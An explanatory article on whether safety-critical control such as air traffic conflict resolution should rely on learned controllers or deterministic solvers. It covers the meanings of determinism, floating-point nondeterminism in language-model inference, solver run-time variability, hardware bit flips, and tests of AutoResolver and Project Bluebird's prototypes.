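# Should safety-critical control be automated with machine learning or deterministic solvers? Determinism, novel situations and air traffic control

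## What is the argument for deterministic control, and what do its terms mean?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) includes reactor shutdown, train braking, emergency call lines and life support for astronauts among its examples. Computers already run much of this equipment. For most of its history, people wrote the programs by hand, so an engineer could in principle trace why a valve closed or a train stopped. With machine learning, a training procedure fits the program to examples instead. Software engineers, human-factors researchers and pilots have argued for years over whether programs made this way should control safety-critical systems.

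In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using SMART, an AI-enabled planning tool, over Washington, and in November it moved to extend the tool to all 22 US air traffic control centres, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). SMART only makes recommendations, which controllers may ignore, but *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) reports that many aviation experts are wary. An older argument about software applies directly to this case. According to this argument, lives should depend on deterministic programs, which give the same output whenever the input and the internal state are the same, and these are also the programs to trust when something unforeseen happens.

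### Solvers and learned controllers

In engineering, a controller is anything that repeats three steps: observe, decide and act. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the boiler on or off. Human air traffic controllers repeat the same steps. They follow aircraft on a display, work out which ones will come too close to each other, and radio an instruction to a pilot. Engineers can automate one step without automating the others. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes driverless cars that use trained image recognition for the observing step. Once the image recognition has labelled something as an animal in the road, the decision to stop comes from a rule.

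A solver is a program that computes an action from an explicit model of the problem, with stated constraints and a stated goal. In a car's sat-nav, for example, the model is the road map, the constraints include one-way streets, and the goal is usually the shortest travel time. It can plan a route that nobody has driven before. The software engineer David Parnas uses the same example in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He observes that people heading somewhere unfamiliar tend to adapt a route they already know, whereas the device calculates one from scratch and often finds a better one.

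A learned controller is a program whose rule for choosing actions was fitted to data or simulated experience rather than written by people. Lewis and Denning (2018), in *Learning Machine Learning*, explain the usual procedure for a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units joined by adjustable weights. Engineers collect many example inputs, each paired with the output they want. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights until the network produces those outputs. For lane keeping in a car, the input could be a camera picture and the output the steering angle that a human driver chose at that moment. Training a controller to copy recorded human decisions is called imitation learning. A car maker can also train only the part that finds the lane lines and leave the steering to a written formula, so a single product may contain both learned and hand-written programs.

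In reinforcement learning, the controller can learn without historical data. It improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximise a numerical reward. Lewis and Denning single out AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without using any human games.

Many older safety systems fit neither definition neatly. They follow "if this, then that" rules written by their designers and don't search for a best action. Participants in the dispute tend to group these systems with solvers, because people wrote both and can read both.

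An unanticipated, or novel, situation is one that neither the designers' requirements nor the training data cover. A journey nobody has made before is not novel for a sat-nav in this sense, because the designers required it to connect any two points on the map. A bridge that collapsed overnight is novel if the designers made no provision for closures and the map still shows a road. Distribution shift is a different and more common problem, in which the situations a learned controller meets in use differ from those in its training. Cummings gives the example of snow that partly covers lane markings. Engineers can foresee snow and write it into the requirements, but the training images may still contain too little of it.

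### The three layers of air traffic safety

Three layers of protection keep aircraft apart, and they differ mostly in how much time is left.

In traffic flow management, planners set routes and times months to hours ahead so that no airport or piece of airspace receives more aircraft than it can handle. SMART belongs to this layer. The aviation magazine Flying describes it as a strategic tool for spotting overloads before they occur, with human controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

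Separation is the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft, typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically en route. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, and controllers have minutes to resolve one. The airspace they watch may be only a few cubic miles near the busiest airports, while a high-altitude sector can exceed 30,000 cubic miles, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*. The boundary between resolving conflicts and managing traffic flow may be moving. AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* puts today's warning of a conflict at about 15 minutes, and quotes the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, as expecting SMART to give one and a half to two hours.

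When separation fails, collision avoidance takes over with only seconds left. Most airliners use the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend. *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, by the former FAA air traffic manager Vincent Bianco, explains that pilots follow such an instruction even when it contradicts the controller on the ground. Automation therefore has more authority in the layers with less time to act, while in the layer with the most time, people can refuse SMART's advice.

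### The argument, and who holds it

The case for deterministic control goes like this:

1. Safety-critical control must behave predictably.
2. It must also cope with situations that nobody anticipated.
3. Learned controllers are products of historical data, and so do neither reliably.
4. Solvers do both.
5. So solvers should do the controlling.

Published versions of the argument tend to include only some of these steps. Parnas comes closest to including them all. On steps 1 and 2, Parnas argues that people can manage with rules of thumb because most people will not follow a rule into doing something stupid, but computers execute their programs unquestioningly, so they need programs "that can be demonstrated to behave correctly in any situation that might arise". On step 3, Parnas classes machine learning as a heuristic, a method based on experience without a supporting theory, and holds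 that it "may fail in unusual situations". Parnas concludes, "Verifiable algorithms are preferable to heuristics."

Two of Parnas's examples illustrate this preference. The first is an early AI doctoral thesis about a program that generated parsers, the part of a compiler that breaks a program into its pieces. The computer scientist Robert Floyd objected that nobody could tell him which class of grammars the program could handle, and he could prove that known mathematical techniques handled more. The second example compares two temperature controls for buildings. An AI program monitored individual rooms and switched heating or cooling on as needed. Experienced engineers built a model of heat flow that included sunlight and the building's orientation, so their system could act before a room grew too warm. It held the temperature steadier and used less energy.

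Parnas, though, asks for proof of correctness, which is different from determinism. Parnas also allows heuristics to choose among several solutions that the specification already accepts, or to speed up a search that will either find a solution or establish that none exists. Parnas wants designers to document a program's domain of applicability, and wants the user to be warned whenever someone applies the program outside that domain. This is more modest than step 2, because a program that raises an alarm at the edge of its domain leaves the novel situation for somebody else to handle.

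Lewis and Denning state step 3 most plainly. They accept that a network usually gives the right output for the examples used to train it, but warn that critical systems will meet new and often unanticipated inputs, and there are many examples of networks responding poorly to these. They call this fragility. Nobody can tell from millions of weights how a network will respond to a new input, so they see no option but to experiment with it and build trust slowly. They say that a trained network computes a fixed function until someone retrains it. Their complaint is therefore about new inputs, not erratic behavior, and they do not argue for solvers.

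A letter to the same journal, reposted as *Case Against Mission Critical Machine Learning* (2019), argues that learned systems can also fail in normal situations, on data extremely similar to the training set. If that is right, step 3 understates the problem, and staying close to familiar conditions does not protect against failure.

Safety assurance is the discipline of justifying confidence in a system before it goes into service. Its traditional approach requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that, from this perspective, such understanding is infeasible for AI and machine learning. They conclude that designers should minimise the trust they place in those components, which is a weaker conclusion than step 5. CANSO, the trade body of air navigation service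 providers, similarly says of air traffic systems that conventional programming, unlike machine learning, was effectively transparent, which let engineers assure safety at each stage of development.

In air traffic control itself, critics of AI usually defend human judgement rather than deterministic solvers. Scientific American applies step 3 to the control tower, arguing that AI is not adaptable enough to handle an emergency well when it departs from historical flight data. It quotes John Leahy, a former chief pilot at British Airways, who calls it "a dangerous path" to suggest that computers can do the job better than humans, and Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot and instructor, who doubts that algorithms alone can make creative decisions. Higgins (2025), in *Air traffic control isn’t the place for AI, aviation CEO says*, reports that Patrick Arnzen, who runs a flight-training company,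 would "never really give the full reins to a computer". These critics accept something like steps 2 and 3, but a solver is also a computer running an algorithm, so by their own reasoning they would have to reject step 4.

Cummings, an engineering professor, similarly criticises machine learning without proposing to replace it with a solver. In the 2021 article she argues that machine learning works upward from sensor data and lacks top-down reasoning, the use of expectation and context to fill in what the sensors miss. People rely on this reasoning when uncertainty is high, so her remedy is to keep human judgement in the loop. She raises the concern again in her 2025 keynote slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, which list "AI blind spots" next to human behaviour and the environment as things designers and testers must deal with.

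A university team in the NASA University Leadership Initiative accepts step 3 but draws the opposite conclusion. It concedes that today's learned methods generalise poorly to unseen conditions and lack formal safety guarantees. But it expects learned components to outperform traditional ones in future aircraft, so it treats these weaknesses as a research problem to solve.

### The reply that fixed rules are the brittle ones

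Cummings's definition of brittleness directly contradicts step 4. She defines it as the failure of "any algorithm" to adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions, so the definition covers hand-written programs too. One of her own cases fits this broad definition. A tractor-trailer backed up slowly towards a driverless shuttle, and its driver expected the shuttle to back up as well. The shuttle had no rule for this situation and could not reverse, so the two collided.

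James Kuchar of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which works on the successor to TCAS, made a similar complaint about TCAS, telling Scientific American that it is "extremely successful but also very rigid". He said it is safe but gives false alarms when aircraft fly close together, which they do more often now than in the 1980s, when its designers worked on it. Bianco adds that its hard-coded rules sometimes clash with controllers' instructions and are difficult to extend to new kinds of aircraft, including uncrewed ones. On this view, the assumptions that designers write into a program reflect the traffic they knew at the time.

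### The reply that the choice is a false one

A third position is that asking which kind of program to use is too coarse. Bianco calls the opposition between good human control and bad autonomous control a category error. He would instead ask which functions of air traffic management are suitable for automation, "at what authority levels, with what failure modes", and who is responsible for the result. His model is ACAS X, the newer collision avoidance system, whose logic was produced by computer optimisation. It may override the controller only as a last resort, only for avoidance manoeuvres that the pilot carries out, and only until the encounter is over.

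Bianco is arguing about humans and machines, but it seems fair to extend his point to solvers and learned controllers. Researchers on MAHALO, a European project, took the same line with a learned system. They built a hybrid machine learning program to detect and resolve en-route conflicts, and asked how much AI to use, where it would help most, and whether it should act alone or support the controller's own decision, according to CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems*. Even Parnas reaches a similar position. He wants researchers to replace general questions about machine intelligence with specific ones, such as whether a computer can safely control the speed of a car that is following another car.

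### Which steps are empirical

The five steps need different kinds of support. Step 1 is a demand, but an unclear one, because "predictably" can mean that the program repeats itself exactly, that its output stays within known limits, or that an engineer can say beforehand what it will do. In a highly rated comment under Slashdot's report on SMART, a reader asks instead to know exactly how the system fails, in what cases, and what happens then.

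Step 2 is also a demand, and its scope is unclear. If it covers every situation that is novel in the strict sense, nobody can write a test for it in advance, because writing the test would mean anticipating the situation. A workable version has to specify how far outside the requirements a controller must cope, and whether a timely warning counts as coping.

Step 3 combines several claims. One is that learned controllers come from historical data, which is a factual claim about how engineers build them and isn't true of those trained in simulators. Another is that they do badly on unfamiliar inputs. Experiments can test this, and the answer can change as methods improve, since Lewis and Denning were writing about the networks of 2018. Whether learned controllers are unpredictable depends on the meaning chosen in step 1.

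Step 4 similarly has two parts. Anyone can check whether a given solver is deterministic by looking at how it works, but checking whether solvers cope with unforeseen situations requires accident reports and operating records.

Step 5 does not follow from the first four steps alone. It also assumes that a solver exists for the task and runs fast enough to be useful, which is an empirical question whose answer may differ among the three layers. And it assumes that the only options are a purely learned controller and a pure solver. The argument gives no reason to rule out combinations, such as a learned controller constrained by a simple written check or a solver supervised by a human.

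## What does determinism guarantee, and can a learned controller have it?

Step 1 of the argument requires predictable behaviour. But engineers who call a program deterministic may mean any of four properties, and a program can have one without the others.

### Four meanings of "deterministic"

In the textbook sense, a deterministic controller is repeatable, meaning that the same input and internal state always produce the same output. Testing depends heavily on this, because an engineer can rerun a failed test, watch the fault happen and check that a repair has removed it. After an accident, investigators can feed the recorded inputs to a copy of the program and see which commands it produces. Aircraft designers also use repeatability to catch hardware faults. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which three channels perform the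 same calculation and a voter picks the majority result. Exact comparison works only if healthy channels produce identical results.

Other engineers use "determinism" to mean bounded response time, a guarantee that the answer always arrives before a deadline. A flight control computer has to issue new commands many times a second, and a correct command that arrives late may be useless. Anyone scheduling several tasks on one processor therefore needs to know the longest time each can take, rather than the average.

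Pilots and air traffic controllers are more likely to want predictability, meaning that a trained user can say beforehand what the program will do. This helps them plan around the automation and notice when it malfunctions. A thermostat is predictable in this sense, but a sat-nav mostly isn't, because few drivers could work out the route themselves, even though the same inputs always produce the same route.

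Finally, a program may be analysable, which means that engineers can establish in advance what it will do across a whole range of inputs, for instance that it never commands a descent below a certain height. An analysable program doesn't have to be repeatable. If a program picks at random from a list of manoeuvres, and engineers have proved that every manoeuvre on the list is safe, they know its choice will be safe even though they can't predict which manoeuvre it will pick.

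### A frozen network is a fixed calculation

Once engineers freeze a trained neural network's weights, every input goes through the same multiplications and additions, which is why Lewis and Denning could call a trained network a fixed function. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He demonstrated this repeatability for a network's main operation, multiplying large tables of numbers. He multiplied the same two tables 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and every result was identical to the last bit.

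A simple network of fixed size also does well on response time, because it performs the same number of operations for every input. It does worse on analysability and predictability to people, where the complaint that learned controllers are unpredictable can be fair.

However, designers can lose repeatability, for example by using random sampling. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then usually draws one at random. Some controllers trained by reinforcement learning choose their actions the same way. Designers can remove the randomness by having the system always take the most probable option. They can also keep it and record the seed, the starting number from which the computer generates its random draws, so that a replay produces the same draws.

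Repeatability is harder to achieve when a system keeps learning in service. Because its weights change during use, it may respond to the same traffic differently in June than it did in May. It could still meet the textbook definition of determinism, because the weights are part of its internal state and the adjustments may themselves be repeatable. But an accident investigator would need the exact weights from the moment of the accident to reproduce what the system did, and a test engineer's results from May might not hold for the system running in June.

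Freezing the weights solves both problems. Engineers can still collect new data, retrain the network and test the result before releasing it as a new version. Until then, the frozen controller can't adjust to a change in traffic, so designers give up a possible way of coping with new conditions in exchange for repeatability.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Language models are the best-studied case of a frozen network whose output varies for the same input. Even with random sampling switched off, commercial services give different answers to the same question because computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

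Computers usually store fractional numbers as floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits, and they round after each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰. Rounding removes the 0.1, so the result is 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, the result is 0.1. In a second example from the lab, adding eight numbers whose true sum is zero gave 102 different totals over 10,000 shuffles.

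He argues that a language model produces an answer without any operations in which the finishing order of the graphics processor's cores matters, so the cores' unpredictable timing does not explain why the order varies in these models. Many engineers had assumed that it did. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes operations that depend on finishing order as uncommon in modern language models.

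According to He, the real cause is server load. A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and its software splits up the sums in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The number of other people using the service therefore affects the rounding in each person's answer. The server would produce the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no user controls that set, so the service looks random to the user.

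He measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, by asking it 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with random sampling off. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When he substituted calculation routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

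That repair slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the repeatable routines. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could force a whole batch through the slower routines and cut the server's output by 56 percent. *CoRun* (2026) describes a method that loses less speed. It mostly keeps the ordinary routines and pads each batch to a constant shape.

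Keeping a constant order within the batch is also not quite enough to guarantee repeatable results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the special modes that two widely used server programs offer for repeatable answers. It varied the batch, how the server cut a long prompt into pieces, and whether the server reused stored intermediate results. In the batch-invariant mode of one program, vLLM, the raw scores of the model Llama3.1-8B matched bit for bit in every comparison, but those of Gemma3-4B matched in none of the 90 comparisons in which only the cutting of the prompt differed. A mismatch in raw scores does not necessarily change any words in the answer.

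Qin and colleagues then built their own server program and produced machine-checked proofs that such variations leave the scores unchanged. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than vLLM's ordinary modes.

Their guarantee holds for a fixed model on a fixed installation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter a model's responses. The effect is strongest in models that reason at length, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning. According to *DiFR* (2025), responses from mixture-of-experts models can also vary because these models send each token through only some parts of the network, and other people's requests can influence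 which parts are used.

These numbers don't apply directly to a learned controller for aircraft, because they come from very large models on shared servers, whose operators vary the batch to save money. A small network on its own processor that handles one input at a time doesn't have that source of variation. Its engineers would still have to repeat their tests after changing the processor. But if engineers can make a language model of this size give exactly the same output for the same input, there is no reason in principle why they couldn't do so with a learned controller.

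### Solvers can lose it too

Many planning problems mix ordinary quantities, such as times, with yes-or-no choices, such as whether a flight takes the northern route. Mixed-integer programming is a standard method for solving them. The solver first drops the requirement that each choice be a strict yes or no, which leaves a much easier problem. If the answer puts half a flight on each of two routes, the solver splits the problem into two versions, one with the flight on the northern route and one without. It keeps splitting and discards any version that cannot beat the best complete plan found so far.

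At many points in this search, several options look equally good. *When Solvers Get Moody* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trivial detail, such as the order in which the options are listed, can then determine which one the solver tries and completely change the rest of the search. Researchers call this performance variability.

A solver's running time on the same problem can vary by a factor of more than 100. Adegbindin and colleagues ran the solver SCIP 100 times on one problem from a public library, changing only the random seed, which in their set-up also shuffled the order of the variables and constraints. Most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 had not finished at the four-hour limit. In an older example they cite, the solver CPLEX took 0.41 seconds on a computer running Linux and 41.39 seconds on one running AIX, another operating system, with the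 same problem and settings.

The solver is still deterministic in the textbook sense. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) points out that even a solver that is sequential and deterministic in principle can vary in this way. With the same seed, ordering and machine, such a solver takes the same path every time, but it has no useful bound on response time.

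When a solver has a deadline, differences in solving time can change its answer. In the 2021 paper, SCIP solved one problem under five orderings of its constraints, and the times ranged from 22 to 100 seconds. A 60-second limit would have cut off one of the five runs, leaving the user with the best plan found by then, if there was one. Even with the ordering fixed, how far a solver gets in 60 seconds depends on how busy the computer is. In a traffic system, the same traffic could also produce a different ordering on another day if the software lists flights in the order their radar messages arrive.

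Parallel search adds another source of variation. When several processor cores explore different branches, a good plan found by one lets the others discard branches early, so the outcome can depend on which core finds a good plan first. Adegbindin and colleagues used a single core for every run, so their figures exclude this effect.

Engineers can make solvers repeatable, as they can language models, but again there are drawbacks. They can make the cores exchange results only at fixed points in the search, which leaves some cores waiting. They can also stop the solver after a fixed number of steps rather than seconds, but it may then miss its deadline, because the same steps take longer on a busy machine. A designer who wants both repeatability and a firm deadline has to set the step limit low enough for the slowest case, which may lead to worse plans.

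How much this variation matters for air traffic depends on the size of the problem. Many of the 1,009 problems that Adegbindin and colleagues studied were essentially stable, and size alone did not explain which ones varied. A conflict between two aircraft may be small enough to solve well inside any deadline, so the variation does no harm. It is more likely to cause trouble in planning a whole country's traffic. *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026), by three of the same researchers, warns of an operational risk wherever an automated process must decide within a time limit, since a few slow runs can determine whether it finishes at all. On this point, a small frozen network has the advantage over a solver that searches.

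### When the hardware breaks the promise

A program is repeatable only as long as the hardware executes it correctly. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigators. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent index of US accident records.

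Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, and fewer than 100 were still waiting for the fix by 1 December, according to *Single Event Upset* from SIDC, the Belgian space-weather centre. Far fewer than 6,000 may have needed work. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the order applied to 2,007 US-registered aircraft but only about 550 might need a repair or replacement.

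The suspected mechanism is a bit flip, in which a high-energy particle passes through a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. SIDC doubts that the particle came from the sun, because no solar proton storm was in progress that day, and considers a cosmic ray more likely. If so, the program kept following its instructions exactly, but with a wrong number in memory. Strictly speaking, it was still deterministic, because the different output came from a changed internal state. But an engineer who replayed the recorded inputs on a healthy computer would not see the nose drop.

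Software still played a part. The suspect computer, which controls the elevators and ailerons, was running a recent release, and the remedy for affected aircraft was to return to the previous one. Daniels, who has written software for airliners, is surprised that an upset followed so soon after the release. He takes this as a sign that bit flips are fairly common and that most aircraft systems tolerate them. If a flip corrupts one of three channels, the other two outvote it. On the Airbus A380's landing gear, his team also stored three copies of every critical value, so the program could detect and restore a damaged copy. He suspects that the new A320 release included a function without enough such protection, but calls this a guess.

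*Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134*, issued by the European regulator EASA in July 2026, still lists a malfunction of the computer only as a "possible contributing factor". It describes the worst case as an elevator movement violent enough to overstress the aircraft's structure.

Bit flips can corrupt a network's stored weights as well as hand-written flight software. Voting among three channels could protect a frozen network too, if all three add numbers in the same order.

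### Wrong in the same way every time

Voting does not protect against a mistake in the program itself. If all three channels run the same faulty program, they produce the same wrong answer and the voter passes it on. Qin and colleagues state that a system can meet their definition of determinism while producing incorrect output or without ever finishing a request. For example, a calculator that always gave 5 for 2 + 2 would be deterministic.

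Engineers can reproduce a fault that repeats, find it and remove it for good, whereas a fault that appears once in a thousand runs may escape every test. But a whole fleet may carry the same software, and until somebody finds the fault, every aircraft that meets the triggering conditions will respond wrongly in the same way. SIDC describes an Airbus A330 that pitched down in 2008, injuring more than 100 passengers. Investigators traced the accident partly to a design limitation in the aircraft's software.

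Repeatability also applies only to identical inputs, and sensors rarely deliver the same input twice. For example, a program might order a turn whenever it predicts that two aircraft will pass within 5 nautical miles. It will always order the turn at a predicted 4.99 miles and do nothing at 5.01, yet that difference of 0.02 miles, about 37 metres, could easily come from an error in the measured positions. The Feynman answers split in a similar way, when a tiny rounding difference changed which of two continuations was selected.

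An engineer would want a limit here on how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. Determinism doesn't provide that limit, so someone has to establish it separately, whether the program is a solver or a network. An engineer who knows that the program is deterministic and has tested it at 5.01 miles can't infer from this what it will do at 4.99.

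## How does a solver keep aircraft apart?

To resolve conflicts, a solver predicts where each aircraft will be over the next several minutes and compares the predictions to find any pair that will come too close. It generates manoeuvres that might separate the pair, checks each one against all the other traffic, and chooses the best of those that are safe. Its model covers how aircraft fly, how far apart they must stay and what makes one manoeuvre better than another. For two aircraft in level flight, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

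### A worked example

Two aircraft fly level at the same altitude, both at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. Their tracks cross at 90 degrees. The first aircraft is 40 miles from the crossing point and the second is 44.

After t minutes the first has 40 − 8t miles left to the crossing and the second has 44 − 8t. The tracks are perpendicular, so Pythagoras gives the distance between the aircraft:

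distance² = (40 − 8t)² + (44 − 8t)²

The distance is smallest when 8t = 42, or after 5.25 minutes. By then the first aircraft is 2 miles past the crossing and the second is 2 miles short of it, so they are √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 miles, apart. The required minimum is 5 miles, so this is a conflict. Setting the distance to 5 and solving for t shows that they lose separation after about 4.9 minutes and regain it 44 seconds later.

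The same method works for any angle and any pair of speeds. If p is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and v is its relative velocity, the two are closest at t = −(p · v) / |v|². *Disjunctive linear separation conditions and mixed-integer formulations for aircraft conflict resolution* (Dias, Hijazi and Rey, 2019) builds on this formula.

The obvious remedy is to delay the second aircraft, which is already due at the crossing later. If it is g miles further from the crossing than the first, the closest approach is g/√2 miles. Now g is 4, and 5 miles of separation requires at least 5√2, or 7.07. The second aircraft must therefore fall back another 3.07 miles, a delay of 23 seconds at 8 miles a minute. This assumes that the aircraft absorbs the whole delay before the two come close, for example by flying a small detour and rejoining its track.

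The first aircraft would need a much longer delay. It would have to lose 83 seconds to drop from 4 miles ahead to 7.07 miles behind. A shorter delay could be worse than doing nothing. If the first aircraft loses exactly 30 seconds, both reach the crossing at the same moment.

Changing one aircraft's speed may not be enough. Dias and colleagues let aircraft slow down by up to 6 percent or speed up by up to 3 percent. If the second aircraft immediately slows by 6 percent, the closest approach is 4.7 miles, just short of the minimum. If the first also speeds up by 3 percent, the distance increases to 5.5 miles. A solver would compare these options with a climb or descent of 1,000 feet and test each against the rest of the traffic, because delaying the second aircraft by 23 seconds could put it in the way of a third.

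### Many aircraft at once

To find the best plan for a whole group, the solver has to choose every aircraft's manoeuvre together. In the version by Dias and colleagues, it picks two numbers for each aircraft i: a speed factor qᵢ, where 1 means no change, and a turn θᵢ. It then minimises the total deviation from the original flight paths,

Σ [ w (qᵢ sin θᵢ)² + (1 − w)(1 − qᵢ cos θᵢ)² ]

subject to these constraints:

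- 0.94 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1.03 for every aircraft
- −30° ≤ θᵢ ≤ 30° for every aircraft
- the distance between every pair of aircraft is at least 5 miles at all future times

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the solver avoids turns compared with speed changes.

The last constraint makes the problem hard because it breaks an assumption behind many fast optimisation methods, that a blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. In the worked example, either the second aircraft arrives at least 23 seconds later than planned, or the first arrives at least 83 seconds later. Averaging the two plans would delay the first aircraft by 30 seconds relative to the second, and they would collide.

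The model includes a yes-or-no variable for every pair of aircraft, which in effect fixes the side on which one passes the other. Once the solver sets this variable, the separation rule becomes simple linear inequalities. But the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs, and 45 yes-or-no choices have about 35 trillion combinations. The splitting method of mixed-integer programming lets the solver discard most of them without checking each one, but how many it can discard depends on the traffic.

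Dias and colleagues timed the solver on a personal computer with a ten-minute limit. Their hardest test placed aircraft evenly around a circle, all heading for the centre at the same speed. The solver took 0.4 seconds for seven aircraft, 8 seconds for nine and 72 seconds for ten, and ran out of time with 11. More realistic patterns were easier. Two crossing streams totalling 30 aircraft took 42 seconds, and a grid of streams with 60 aircraft took about two minutes. When speeds and headings varied randomly, groups of 20 aircraft took a quarter of a second on average, but 72 of the 100 groups of 40 hit the limit.

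Whenever the solver ran out of time in the circle tests, it had already found a conflict-free plan and was still trying to prove that no better one existed. The passengers would therefore have been safe but might have flown further than necessary. For 11 aircraft, the plan's objective value, which the solver tries to minimize, was within 2 percent of the best possible. For 15, the solver could not rule out a plan with an objective value about a quarter as large.

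### From conflict probes to AutoResolver

Air traffic services have already automated the first two steps. A conflict probe predicts trajectories and warns the controller when two aircraft will come too close. Examples include the FAA's User Request and Evaluation Tool and iFACTS, at the British air traffic company NATS. *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control* (Erzberger, 2006) reports that controllers had by then used conflict detection systems for more than 20 years.

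The remaining steps are still manual. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that the tools in service do not suggest what to do about a conflict, and that no system in operation makes the decision for controllers. The closest is ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol, and it also relies on heuristics. Operational use has therefore not yet shown that solvers are the safe choice for this part of separating aircraft, as the argument for deterministic control claims they are.

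Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Air Traffic Control Automation* (Spencer, 1989) describes a rule-based program at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that generated plans and passed each one to a set of "critics". Each critic was a separate piece of code that checked for one kind of fault, such as a conflict or a descent that started too late, and gave the plan a penalty score. The program ranked plans by the weighted sum of their scores, lowest first.

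The program handled the two easiest of the 18 training problems that the Boston control centre used for new controllers. One of its mistakes shows why checking against all traffic is harder than it looks. A flight descending into Boston was in conflict with an aircraft passing overhead. The program tested sending the Boston flight underneath, but rejected this because it caused a second conflict with another aircraft. An earlier descent would have taken the flight below both, but the program searched only one change ahead, so it never found that plan.

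NASA's AutoResolver, designed by Heinz Erzberger, starts with a pair of aircraft that a conflict probe predicts will get too close. It matches the conflict to one of 12 types, each with a ranked list of manoeuvres based partly on what controllers do. It takes the first manoeuvre and calculates a full trajectory from the aircraft's thrust and drag and the forecast winds. Then it checks the trajectory against every other aircraft in the area. If the check fails, it tries the next manoeuvre.

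AutoResolver avoids the combinatorial problem by moving one aircraft at a time and treating every other aircraft's plan as fixed. The original version stopped at the first manoeuvre that worked. Users wanted alternatives, so the later version described in *Automated Conflict Resolution, Arrival Management and Weather Avoidance for ATM* (Erzberger, Lauderdale and Chu, 2010) keeps searching and picks the manoeuvre with the least delay. This is often a shortcut. If a flight plan bends, sending the aircraft straight to a later point on the route can both resolve the conflict and save time.

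The 2006 tests used a day of recorded flight plans for the airspace around Cleveland, one of the busiest in the US. The simulator produced 830 conflicts at that day's traffic level and 5,963 at roughly triple the traffic. AutoResolver resolved every conflict except some between aircraft converging on the same arrival point, where its success rate was 99 percent at normal traffic and 90 to 94 percent at the higher levels. According to Erzberger, those failures occurred because more flights were arriving than the arrival point could take, and a rule said no aircraft should be delayed more than five minutes. The upgraded version cut the average delay for the other conflicts by about two-thirds, to roughly 10 seconds at triple traffic.

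These are strong results, with more traffic than any controller had ever handled. But the same simulator supplied the predictions and flew the aircraft, so the tests provide little evidence of what happens when real aircraft do not follow the predicted paths. In later simulations, human controllers used AutoResolver as an adviser. Erzberger and colleagues report that the controllers generally found its solutions acceptable and could handle substantially more traffic.

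### Separated, but not safe

A solver can keep aircraft 5 miles apart and still fail a controller's exam. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a simulation of British airspace in which programs can take the same exercises as trainee controllers. Carvell and colleagues had instructors mark two of the project's prototypes, Hawk and Falcon, on three half-hour runs each. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers. Falcon uses an optimiser that repeatedly varies the planned routes and levels and keeps the better versions.

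The assessors wrote that separation held throughout for both programs, yet both received "unsatisfactory" for safety. In August 2025, after the engineers revised Hawk, it passed in controlling, planning and coordination but failed safety again, with one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

Trainees learn that "ensure" means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction reaches the pilots. In the worked example, a controller might leave both aircraft on their crossing tracks and plan to turn one in three minutes. The turn would work, but if the radio failed before then, the aircraft would pass 2.8 miles apart, so an instructor would mark the plan as unsafe.

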